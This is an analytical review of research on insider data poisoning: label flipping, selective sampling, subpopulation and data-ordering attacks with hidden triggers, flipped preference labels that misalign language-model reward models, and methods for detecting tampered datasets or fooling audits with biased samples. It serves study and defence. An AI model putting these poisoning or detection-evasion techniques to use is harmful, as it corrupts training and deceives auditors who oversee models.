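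de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, offer what they believe are the first guarantees for estimating flip rates from a limited sample. For each class, they look for a group of records, above some minimum size, in which that label is as common as possible, and then read the flip rates off the labels in the group. The guaranteed error has two parts. One falls as the group grows. The other is a bias that depends on how many records in the group really belong to another class, and where anchor points are missing no amount of data removes it entirely.

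The guarantee is weak for the bank. Even if the group contained all 2,000 true frauds and nothing else, the sampling part of the error bound would be about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If 2% of the group were legitimate payments, bias could add another 5 points. Such guarantees tend to be pessimistic, but this one could not rule out that an insider had flipped 100 of the frauds, or 5%.

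A bigger problem is the standard assumption in this work that flips depend only on the true class and not on the description. de Juan and colleagues note that this works well in practice even where noise varies between records. Careless annotators' errors may roughly fit the assumption, but an insider has good reason to violate it. Suppose the insider relabels all 500 frauds from one district and no others. The method looks for the payments most consistently labeled as fraud, and will find them in the other districts, where nearly every obvious fraud still has the right label. It will estimate a flip rate close to zero, even though a quarter of all frauds are now mislabeled.

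Without such assumptions, the problem has no unique answer. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) explains that one set of flip rates can often be split into two successive stages, so the labels after the first stage could pass for the true labels just as well as the real ones. To select one explanation when several fit, *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) chooses the solution in which the classes are cleanest, and *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) extends the irreducibility condition to more than two classes.

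Another approach is to use more labels. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses correlations among the labels on multi-label records to identify the flip rates. For example, a bank might record whether it refunded the customer as well as whether the payment was fraudulent. If refunds continue at the old rate while fraud labels decline, the mismatch could indicate that some fraud was mislabeled, but only if the insider couldn't edit the refund records too.

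## Experiments on attacks: the damage done by relabelling and selective sampling

A change in class composition matters only if it makes the trained model worse. To measure this, researchers train one model on the original data and another on an altered copy, then compare their errors. The damage depends more on which records they alter than on how many. Some models lose less than one percentage point of accuracy when a fifth of the labels are wrong, while others lose a third of their accuracy on one group of people after a few dozen edits.

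### Random relabelling

Flipping labels at random does little harm per edit. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested the effect of flipping 5% to 20% of labels in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. On MNIST, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy at the 20% level. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points.

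Flipping the same percentage of labels in every class does more damage to small classes. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) did this with seven families of malware, which had between 53 and 4,360 samples each. If 10% of labels are flipped and each is equally likely to become any of the other six families, the smallest family loses about 5 of its 53 samples and gains about 133 that belong elsewhere. Nearly three quarters of the samples with its label are then mislabelled. But the family also more than triples in size, which anyone who counts labels would notice.

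An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more damage with fewer flips. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) treats the choice as an optimisation problem with a fixed limit on the number of flips. A simpler strategy is to flip labels in only one class. Zhao and colleagues give the example of spam filters, which become much worse at detecting spam when a small fraction of the spam in their training data is labelled "legitimate".

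### Relabelling one rare class

Dahme tested relabelling on about 9,600 sound clips of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips, trams 6.3% and trucks 2.7%, and the rest were buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme picked trucks at random from the training set, changed their labels to "car", and trained a small neural network on the altered data. Each level of poisoning was run three times with different random seeds.

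| Trucks relabelled as cars | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

In a second experiment, Dahme also stamped a bright square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks, hoping the model would learn to treat the square as a trigger. The model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not they had the square, so the square added nothing to the effect of the relabelling.

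Overall accuracy is a poor alarm for this attack, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let s_k be the share of test cases that belong to class k, and a_k the fraction of them that the model gets right. Overall accuracy is the sum of s_k a_k over all classes. If an attack lowers accuracy on class c from a_c to a_c′ and changes nothing else, then

fall in overall accuracy = s_c (a_c − a_c′) ≤ s_c

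because a_c − a_c′ cannot exceed 1. Losing every truck costs at most 2.7 points, and losing every fraud would cost the bank at most 2.

Dahme presents this bound as valid for any model and any attack, but it holds only if the attack doesn't reduce accuracy on the other classes and the attacked class has the same share of the test set as of the training data, from which Dahme takes the figure. If the relabelled trucks also lead the model to classify buses as cars, accuracy can fall further. In a test set with equal numbers of all six vehicles, trucks would make up 16.7%, and misclassifying them all could lower accuracy by 16.7 points.

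The bound also does not support Dahme's conclusion that the attack is "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring. 94.87% is 37 out of 39, which suggests a test set of about 1,440 clips, 39 of them trucks. At 87.6% accuracy, the standard error on that many clips is about 0.9 points, so a fall of 2.6 points would put accuracy about three standard errors below a known baseline. Comparing both models on the same clips would be even more sensitive. Dahme argues that ordinary variation between training runs would hide the loss, but gives no figure for that variation.

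### Doubts about the truck results

The reported accuracy stayed at 87.6%, which is hard to explain. If the clean model almost never classified a truck as a car and the poisoned model did so 95.7% of the time, the poisoned model should have misclassified about 37 test clips that the clean model classified correctly. That should have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, to about 85.0%.

The other classes might have improved by the same amount, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. The clean model might have been misclassifying trucks as something other than cars, such as buses, which would already have counted as errors. Or the clean rate of "about 0%" might be wrong, and the model was already classifying most trucks as cars before any labels were changed. That would also explain why 192 edits did no more damage than 48. The baseline is only 3.2 points better than a model that answers "car"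 every time, so poor performance on trucks would not be surprising. The clean model's accuracy on each class would settle the question, but Dahme doesn't report it.

The figure of 192 relabelled trucks adds to the doubt because it is impossible: the training set held only about 182. Relabelling even 182 would have left the model no labelled trucks to learn from. The smallest attack changed 48 labels, which is 0.5% of all the clips but about 0.7% of the training portion, if that portion is 70% of the data, as 182 of 260 trucks suggests.

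The baseline accuracy is plausible, since a summary of the dataset's own paper, *MELAUDIS*, gives 82.84% for a similar kind of network and input. A smaller sign of carelessness is that Dahme's reference list credits the recordings to "R. Aucouturier et al." rather than to Parineh (2024), who published them in *MELAUDIS*. The experiment is weak evidence about how many edits an attacker needs, but the case against relying on overall accuracy still holds because it is based on the algebra.

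### Counting the trucks

A count of labels would have given some warning. Relabelling 48 trucks reduces their number from about 260 to 212. In a sample of 9,600 clips, the count for a class with a true share of 2.7% varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 16, so the fall is three standard deviations if the true share is known. Someone who has only an earlier sample of the same size to compare with must allow for chance in both counts, which raises the standard deviation to about 22 and makes the fall only about two standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap that large about once in 30 comparisons, and more often when someone watches six classes at once.

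At the bank, relabelling a quarter of the frauds moved the count by 11 standard deviations because there were 2,000 frauds. The small number of trucks makes that class easy to damage and the damage hard to see in a count. Traffic also changes for honest reasons. For example, a new weight limit on one road could remove 48 trucks from the sample.

Dahme recommends cryptographically signing the label files and checking accuracy class by class, which would easily expose a model that gets 37 of 39 trucks wrong.

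### Choosing records without changing labels

An insider who can't change labels can still choose which records enter the training set. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, compared attackers who can change labels with attackers who can't. In what they call adversarial sampling, the attacker adds real records with their correct labels. In adversarial labelling, the attacker may also flip the labels of the added records.

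The models in these experiments were logistic regressions, trained on two datasets common in fairness research. COMPAS has 5,278 criminal records, each labelled with whether the person reoffended. Adult has 48,842 census records, each labelled with whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some of the models had to satisfy equalized odds, a fairness rule that requires two groups to have equal error rates among people with the same true label. The two groups differ by race in COMPAS and by gender in Adult.

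The attacker added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. The table gives accuracy on clean test data under the most damaging attack of each type. The fairness gap is the largest difference in error rates that the model is allowed to have on its training data.

| Dataset and permitted fairness gap | No attack | Correct labels only | Labels may be flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no fairness rule | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
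| COMPAS, gap up to 10 points | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| COMPAS, gap up to 1 point | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| COMPAS, no gap | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Adult, no fairness rule | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Adult, gap up to 1 point | 93.8% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Adult, no gap | 92.7% | 89.3% | 81.1% |

The stricter fairness rules generally made the attacks more damaging because of how they weight small groups. In the clean COMPAS training set of about 2,111 records, the smallest combination of group and label held 7.2%, or about 152 records. Chang and colleagues found that their most effective attack put most of its 211 added records into this subgroup and chose ones that were hard for the model to classify.

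These additions have little effect on a model without a fairness rule, which got almost none of them right and kept most of its accuracy elsewhere. If all 211 landed in the subgroup and a model under equalized odds got them all wrong, its error rate there would be at least 58%. To satisfy equalized odds, the model must either learn the added records or make more mistakes on the roughly 671 people in the larger group who have the same label. Chang and colleagues observed that the larger group did lose more accuracy.

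The attack also reduced fairness. On COMPAS, adversarial sampling widened the gap on test data from 7 to 53 percentage points for the model whose fairness rule allowed no gap in the training data. For the model without a fairness rule, the gap rose from 21 to 26 points.

The bank might have a similar weakness without any fairness rule. Teams often give rare classes more weight so that each class counts equally in training. With 2% fraud, each fraud record, including any that an insider adds or removes, then counts as much as 49 legitimate ones. Chang and colleagues did not test class weights, so this is an extrapolation from the mechanism they found.

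The COMPAS figures probably exaggerate the damage an attacker can do with correctly labelled records. A model trained on the original data is only 66.6% accurate. Chang and colleagues raised this baseline to about 94% by removing the hardest-to-classify 40% of records from the training and test data. They then gave those records to the attacker, where they made up 80% of the pool. The hard records were not enough by themselves, since adding them at random barely affected the model without a fairness rule. But a real insider would not have a supply of hard records that had been kept out of the training set.

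For Adult, the researchers removed only the hardest 10%, and the ordinary model lost 0.3 points when the attacker added correctly labelled examples and 5 points when the attacker could flip labels. Selective sampling therefore looks weak against an ordinary model with plenty of data, but much more dangerous where training gives a small group extra weight.

Counting labels would probably reveal the COMPAS attack. If all the added records carried the rarer label, its share would rise from 39% to about 44.5%, an increase of more than five standard errors. But every added record is genuine, and an honest effort to collect more data on an under-represented group could produce the same counts. Chang and colleagues note that the attack resembles historical discrimination or selection bias.

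### Poisoning one group within the data

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to make a model fail on one group without affecting its performance on everyone else. Their attacker is an outsider who has similar data and can add records to the training set but can't change existing ones. The attacker picks a group and adds records from it, all with the same wrong label. The researchers defined some groups by known attributes such as age and race, and others by sorting the data into 100 clusters based on a neural network's representations.

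The attack was most effective on large pretrained networks that the researchers retrained in full. The five worst-hit clusters of CIFAR-10 images lost an average of 61.6 points of accuracy when the attacker added as many poisoned records as the cluster had genuine ones. That was about 181 records per cluster, in a training set of 25,000. In UTKFace, where the model classified face photographs by gender, adding 38 records to 7,000 lowered accuracy by an average of 38.5 points for the five worst-hit clusters and by 2.9 points for everyone else. The attack did less damage on film reviews, where the five worst-hit clusters lost 12.9 points, or 30.3 when the attacker doubled the number of poisoned reviews.

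These averages cover the clusters that turned out to be damaged most, so they don't predict what would happen to a group chosen in advance. In a smaller model of the face data, with two poisoned records for each genuine one, the worst five groups defined by race and age lost 19.2 points on average, while the worst five clusters lost 33.5. The damage also depended on the attacker's knowledge of the model. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find the CIFAR-10 clusters, the damage fell from about 62 points to 16.

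*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that vulnerability varied widely across groups in the Adult data, even under stronger attacks that alter descriptions as well as labels.

An insider would need fewer edits than this outsider. Adding 38 wrong labels to 38 right ones splits the group evenly, but someone who can edit the existing records gets the same split by relabelling 19 of the 38, without enlarging the dataset. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines the attack this way, as a transformation of the training set.

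Neither version would stand out in a count of the face labels. If men and women are roughly equal in number, the count of each in 7,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 42, so even 38 extra records are within ordinary variation.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners have no defence against the attack. One example is a learner that assigns each group the most common label within it. Once an attacker has added as many wrong labels to a group as there are right ones, the learner cannot distinguish the genuine half from the poisoned half. The neural networks in the experiments were less fragile, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisoned records as genuine ones. The proof covers only automatic defences. People could find the failure by compiling a carefully labelled validation set, but only if it included the attacked group.

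### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker can damage a neural network without changing the training set. A network learns from small batches of records, adjusting itself after each batch, and the standard training method assumes that the batches are random samples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that someone who controls the delivery of the data can do this damage by breaking that assumption. Their attacker trains a small model alongside the real one, uses it to estimate which records are difficult for the real model, and arranges the data accordingly.

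On CIFAR-10, a model trained normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Putting whole batches in a harmful order reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual records between batches did far more damage. The models' best accuracy was then 31%, which they reached in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing, and after that they did little better than guessing. A model that sorts news stories by topic was almost unaffected by the order of batches but lost between 2 and 34 points when the attacker regrouped the records.

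Training programs commonly draw new batches in every epoch as a precaution, which makes the weaker attack, reordering, much less effective. With this precaution, reordering lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models by at most 1.6 points, but regrouping remained destructive.

The attack closest to changing class proportions is a single epoch in which every batch contains only one class. The full dataset keeps its class proportions, but each training step uses only cats, for example, or only trucks. Shumailov and colleagues found that this was the worst of the one-epoch attacks they tried, and that the effects of such an attack could last for more than 90 further epochs. Counting the classes in the whole dataset or comparing the files with an old copy would not reveal it, because the files are unchanged. Counting the classes in each batch would reveal it immediately but wouldn't prove intent,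 since an engineer who stores records by class and forgets to shuffle them produces the same batches.

In another version, the attacker repeats some records and omits others to plant a hidden trigger. An attacker with full access to the model got a flag-like trigger to work on 91% of test images, compared with more than 99% for the usual method of altering images. Without that access, the rate was 56%. A trigger made of nine white lines worked on 34% of images with full access and 18% without it, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Results varied a lot with the attacker's target class.

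Newer work that changed only the order of the data had a smaller effect. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, explicitly consider an insider who controls data preparation. They chose 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and placed them first, in an order meant to make parts of the network permanently inactive. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. Each figure comes from a single run, and placing 20 images first did more damage than placing 50, so a difference of this size could be chance. Adding 200 synthetic images with the same label usually left accuracy at 86–88%, but the attacker has to create new records to do this.

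Two papers propose ways to secure the order of training examples. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) considers a model that prepares training data for another model and could influence it through the order of the examples. It recommends that an independent process randomise the order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes computing the random seed from the dataset, so that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order. This prevents whoever runs the training from choosing a convenient order, but it doesn't address labels that were already wrong.

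### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the choices directly. With either method, an insider can flip a label by swapping the preferred answer with the rejected one. Each pair still has one preferred and one rejected answer, so counting labels can't reveal the change.

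In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a training platform that secretly relabels its customers' data. The customer wants a model that avoids hate speech. The platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs related to hate speech and flips the labels on some or all of them, leaving other topics alone. Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models on the altered data.

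| Share of targeted pairs flipped | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 (small) accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Even after the platform flipped every targeted pair, accuracy fell by only 6.7 and 3.3 points. The clean reward models were already wrong about a third of the time, so a customer could easily mistake the drop for the effect of noisy data. Entezami and Naseh report that the corrupted reward models still steered language models towards undesirable behaviour on the targeted topic. Both reward models are very small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

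Theory gives some idea of how many flips an attacker needs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for log-linear models, in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. The gradient of the training loss gives the direction and strength with which the data push the weights. Yang and colleagues prove that flipping one pair changes this push by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. An attacker who wants a particular final model must therefore find a set of flips whose combined effect cancels the push of the honest data away from it. If g is the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's chosen model and β is a DPO setting, then

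number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / 2β

because no single flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. The loss is a sum over all pairs, so for a fixed target g will usually grow with the dataset, and so will the minimum number of flips. The bound is not a guarantee of success. Finding the right set is a computationally hard problem in general, and some targets have no solution. In tests with features from a public dataset of human preferences, success depended heavily on how the pairs' features related to each other.

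Researchers studied attacks that add preference pairs before they studied attacks that flip preference labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analysed adding pairs and left flipping for future work. Defences are newer still, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a gap in methods for protecting models trained on a fixed preference dataset from flips chosen to produce a particular behaviour. It also notes that annotators' mistakes and a shortage of experts introduce honest errors into the same labels.

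### From the laboratory to an insider

The numbers in these experiments are hard to apply to a large organisation because the attacked classes and groups were so small. The most vulnerable subgroup in COMPAS, for example, had only about 152 people. Researchers would need to repeat one attack on datasets of different sizes to find out whether a model with 50,000 examples of its rare class would fail at the same proportion of wrong labels.

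The researchers also knew their targets and had correct test labels, so they could measure success exactly and report the groups that suffered most. An insider has to choose a target before seeing the result, but often has the real training data and can rehearse on a copy. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments had only similar data. Their results could therefore overstate or understate what an insider would achieve.

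The experiments also included no colleagues who might notice the edits. They measured the harm done by edits that reached the model and did not estimate how many would get that far. Anyone who plays a relabelled clip may hear a truck and realise the label is wrong, and a reviewer may ask why one analyst has cleared so many disputed payments. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing each wrong label, independently of the others, 48 edits would all escape notice only about 9% of the time.

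These experiments also do not test random deletion, the change that is hardest to distinguish from honest drift. For example, an insider might remove a random quarter of a rare class and change nothing else. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who might ignore some records and include others, but their tests only add records. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker can leave records out of batches, but picks the replacements to steer the model.

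## Experiments on detecting altered composition in a fixed dataset

Researchers have tested many ways to detect tampering in a fixed dataset. The methods differ mainly in what the investigator needs beforehand, which may be an older class count, a sample the suspect never touched, or a training set whose labels are mostly right. Few experiments changed class proportions. Most used honest labelling mistakes or images with small, deliberate alterations, so their detection rates do not apply directly to insider manipulation.

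### Counts and errors by class

The easiest check compares the class counts in the new batch with those in a trusted older one. A chi-squared test squares the difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The investigator sets the false alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. The test would almost always detect the bank's drop of 500 fraud cases, but it can't distinguish an honest decline from deletion or relabelling.

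Error rates for each class are more informative if the model was trained before the suspect had access to the data. After the insider relabels 500 frauds as legitimate, the trusted classifier from the earlier example flags about 1,430 of the payments labelled legitimate, which is about 14 standard deviations above the normal level of about 985. A real decline in fraud or a random deletion would not produce this excess, but a new labelling rule could.

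The investigator can also train a new model on the suspect batch and measure its errors on trusted labels. This shows whether the change harmed performance but does not identify the cause, since a model may get worse at detecting fraud because it had fewer examples of fraud to learn from.

### Comparing features with an untouched sample

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of records could plausibly come from the same distribution. Images are hard to compare directly, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, reduced each image to a few numbers and tested those. The reduction that worked best overall was a classifier trained on the old data, which turns each image into ten class probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Because there are ten tests, the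 method raises an alarm only if at least one is significant at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false alarm rate to about 5%.

In one simulated change, the researchers removed 10%, 50% or all of one class from a set of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, just as an insider could by deleting them. The table compares how often the test detected this removal with how often it detected moderate rotation, shifting and zooming of the images.

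| New images available | Class removal detected | Altered images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7% | 67% |
| 500 | 33% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 100% |

The detection rates for class removal are averages over the three sizes of removal. If the test detected every removal of half or all of the class, a rate of 70% means that it detected only one in ten of the smallest removals, which lowered the class share from 10% to about 9.1%.

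The bank's change is even smaller, moving the share of payments that the trusted classifier flags from 2.78% to 2.34%. With 100,000 payments in each batch, the difference is about six standard deviations. With 10,000, it is about two, and the test has roughly an even chance of detecting the change. With 1,000, the test is nearly useless.

Like the gap calculation described earlier, a test on features cannot distinguish an honest decline in fraud from random deletion of fraud records, but it can provide useful evidence when it detects no change. If the labels show a fall in fraud and a large sample of features shows none, somebody relabelled records or changed the labelling rule.

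A test may also detect a real difference that has an innocent cause. When Rabanser and colleagues tested the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, which was generally assumed to be random, they found a difference far too large to be chance. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open. This difference did not harm the classifier.

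Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, and used it to select the most unusual new images for a person to label. If the original model got many of these wrong, the change was probably harmful. This helps when someone has altered or added records, but after a deletion the relevant records are gone. The researchers also state that their approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks, because it reduces each image to a few numbers and many different images can produce the same ones.

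### Looking for wrong labels

Label-error finders need no outside sample. They look for records whose labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, so they depend on most labels being right. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built on the assumption that mislabelling depends only on a record's true class. It works in three steps:

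1. Train a model on part of the data and predict class probabilities for the rest, rotating the parts until every record has a prediction from a model that did not learn from its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the records that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. If a record labelled "legitimate" has a fraud probability above the fraud threshold, count it as a probable fraud. The counts for all pairs of labels, suitably rescaled, estimate how often each true class received each label.

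If the bank's insider relabels 500 frauds at random, a good model will give the most obvious kinds of fraud a probability of about 75%, since a quarter of them now have the wrong label. It will give about 50% to payments that fit the burst pattern. With a fraud threshold of 60%, the method flags relabelled frauds of the obvious kinds but misses those that fit the burst pattern. Relabelling every fraud from one district defeats this method, as it does flip-rate estimates, because the model learns to classify such payments as legitimate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a later paper on the method, also lists errors in the predicted probabilities as a cause of failure.

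Automated checks often miss even honest labeling mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared confident learning with a manual review of 40,000 scanned document pages, which found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on which of 11 models supplied the probabilities, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. A simpler rule, which flags every page where the model disagrees with the label, found 24% to 38% of them, but about half or more of the pages it flagged had correct labels.

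Results on medical images were somewhat better. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning found 42.3% of the mislabelled images in a set of chest X-rays, though results varied widely between runs. It often ranked suspicious images well but set its thresholds badly. The paper's own detector usually outperformed confident learning with pretrained networks, but its advantage shrank when the networks were trained from scratch.

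False alarms become a bigger problem when wrong labels are rare, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out. At the bank, a finder that caught 42% of the 500 relabelled frauds and wrongly flagged 1% of the 98,000 legitimate payments would flag about 1,190 payments in total, of which only 18% would be mislabelled. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compared such finders on datasets with known rates of wrong labels between 9% and 40%, against 0.5% at the bank. The benchmark also assumes that someone then corrects the flagged labels perfectly, which is optimistic in general and more so if the insider makes the corrections.

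A flag for a possible label error is weak evidence of tampering. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning to CIFAR-10 and found that human annotators had no uncertainty about more than 30% of the images the method flagged.

Nearest-neighbour checks rely on the same principle. Deep k-NN flags a record if its label differs from the most common label among the k records with the most similar features. This can work well for scattered errors in a distinct class, but fraud overlaps with legitimate behaviour. For example, 298 payments fit the burst pattern, and 200 of them are frauds. Suppose that each one's nearest neighbours are the other 297. After the insider relabels 50 frauds as legitimate, the group has 150 fraud labels and 148 legitimate ones. The check flags all 148 legitimate labels, of which 50 are wrong. If the insider relabels two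 more frauds, most of the labels are legitimate, and the check instead flags the 148 remaining fraud labels. A team that corrected flagged labels automatically would then mark every remaining fraud in the group as legitimate.

When a label-error finder does work, it distinguishes relabelling from the other two explanations for the bank's data, an honest decline and deletion, because neither of those adds wrong labels. It cannot distinguish an attack from careless annotation or a new labelling rule.

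### Detectors built for crafted inputs

SAGE, by Han and colleagues, starts from a few records that an expert has already verified as clean or poisoned. In the main experiment there were 22 of them, two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate set of pictures turns each image into a list of features. Every remaining training image i then gets the score

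score(i) = Σ w_ij g_j / Σ w_ij

where the sums run over the verified images j, g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the weight w_ij grows exponentially with the similarity between i and j. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven attacks that alter images slightly and leave the labels alone. Three of these aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. In every CIFAR-10 test of these three, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% to at most 5%. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and a third to a half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The other four attacks plant hidden triggers. They worked on about 90% or more of test images before cleaning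 and still worked on 13% to 46% afterward.

These results provide little evidence about detecting changed composition. SAGE computes its score from the picture alone, so a mislabelled frog and a correctly labelled copy would get the same score. The published version therefore cannot pick out random relabelling, and it cannot score examples that have been deleted. If an insider relabelled one distinctive kind of fraud, SAGE might find that kind using two verified examples, but it would also remove the correctly labelled payments that resemble them.

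The Conformal Separability Test, from *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For a given input, each model produces a set of plausible labels whose p-values exceed a threshold ε. A label's p-value measures how ordinary it would be for that input, judged against the model's training data. The test flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. If the two datasets are independent and their records are in no meaningful order, the probability of a flag should be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 5%.

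In one experiment the attacker put a small patch on some CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels. The test missed 1.2% of held-out images with the patch and falsely flagged 1.6% of clean ones. On road signs it missed 1.4% and raised no false alarms. It was less accurate against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters a few images to make the model misclassify a different image. There it missed 9% and had a 3% false alarm rate.

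According to the paper's theorem, any effective attack of this type is detectable. But an attack counts as effective only if the suspect model gives confidently different answers from the clean one, so the theorem means only that comparing the two models will reveal the difference. Either relabelling at the bank or a legitimate new rule could produce such a difference. The definition covers attacks that transform chosen records and keep the dataset the same size, which excludes deletion. The paper also excludes attacks that add only true records.

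### Choosing true records that look representative

None of these experiments involved an insider who chose records specifically to pass a two-sample test. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) presents a method for doing this, though in an audit rather than in training. A company whose decisions favour one group publishes a sample of true records as evidence that it is fair. The auditor calculates demographic parity, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. The company wants a sample that makes this difference small and that nobody can distinguish from a random one.

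Case-control sampling, the crude approach, sorts the records into four bins by group and decision and draws a chosen number at random from each. This equalises the rates but distorts other features. If the company approves loans mainly on income, a sample with extra rejected men will contain too many poor men.

Stealthily biased sampling keeps the chosen bin totals but selects carefully within each bin. An honest sample of K records out of N gives every record the same selection probability, ν_i = K/N. The dishonest company looks for other probabilities μ_i that

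minimise W(μ, ν), subject to Σ μ_i = k_b within each bin b

where k_b is the number of records it wants from that bin. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A company that needs fewer approved men in the sample will leave out those who closely resemble someone it keeps.

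Fukuchi and colleagues solve this as a minimum-cost flow problem, which finds the lowest-cost way to send a given amount through a network. K units flow from a source into the bins, and each bin b can take k_b of them. The units then flow to individual records, at most one unit each, and from there to the records of the original dataset, each of which accepts K/N. Only this last step has a cost, which is the distance between the two records. The minimum-cost flow gives the selection probabilities. The calculation took a few seconds for a few thousand records but became impractical at around 10,000, so for larger data the researchers averaged 30 solutions on random subsets of 4,000.

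### The theorem on detectability

The paper also offers a proof that such samples are hard to detect. Someone flips a fair coin and gives the detector either an honest or a biased sample of K records. The detector's advantage is the amount by which its chance of guessing correctly differs from one half, so 0 is worthless and 0.5 is perfect. This detector knows the true distribution and applies a KS test. The theorem assumes that the honest distribution is not too concentrated, meaning that the records within a distance ε of any point make up at most (ε/C)^s of the total, for some constants C and s. For any KS threshold above a small minimum, it then states that

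advantage ≤ (K/C)^(1/s) W(μᴷ, νᴷ) + 4 K! ((1 + TV)/K)ᴷ

Here μᴷ and νᴷ are the distributions of whole samples, and TV is the total variation distance between the bin shares of the biased and honest samples. The second term approaches zero as K grows, because K! grows roughly like (K/e)ᴷ and 1 + TV is always less than e. That leaves the Wasserstein term, which Fukuchi and colleagues argue their method minimizes.

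The bound cannot be correct as printed. It measures the distance between two samples by the smallest distance between any pair of corresponding records, so two samples that match in a single pair count as identical. Suppose honest incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a biased sample puts 40% of its records below 0.3 instead of 30%. Two samples of 10,000 can be paired so that each pair matches with 90% probability. At least one pair is then virtually certain to match, which makes W and the bound practically zero. Yet a KS test with a threshold of 0.05 would almost never be wrong, since the real gap is 0.1 and chance gaps at that sample size are around 0.01.

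Using the largest distance might repair the proof, but the factor K would then make the bound uninformative for large samples. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental.

### Results on loans, COMPAS and Adult

In an artificial example, a lender approves people with incomes above 0.3 in one group and above 0.5 in the other, so the approval rates are 70% and 50%. The lender publishes 200 of 1,000 cases, chosen so that both rates are about 60%. The detector has 200 other cases, without the decisions, and runs KS tests on income. Over 100 repetitions, the tests rejected the stealthily biased samples about 5% of the time, as often as honest samples. The tests rejected case-control samples more often when run on each group separately.

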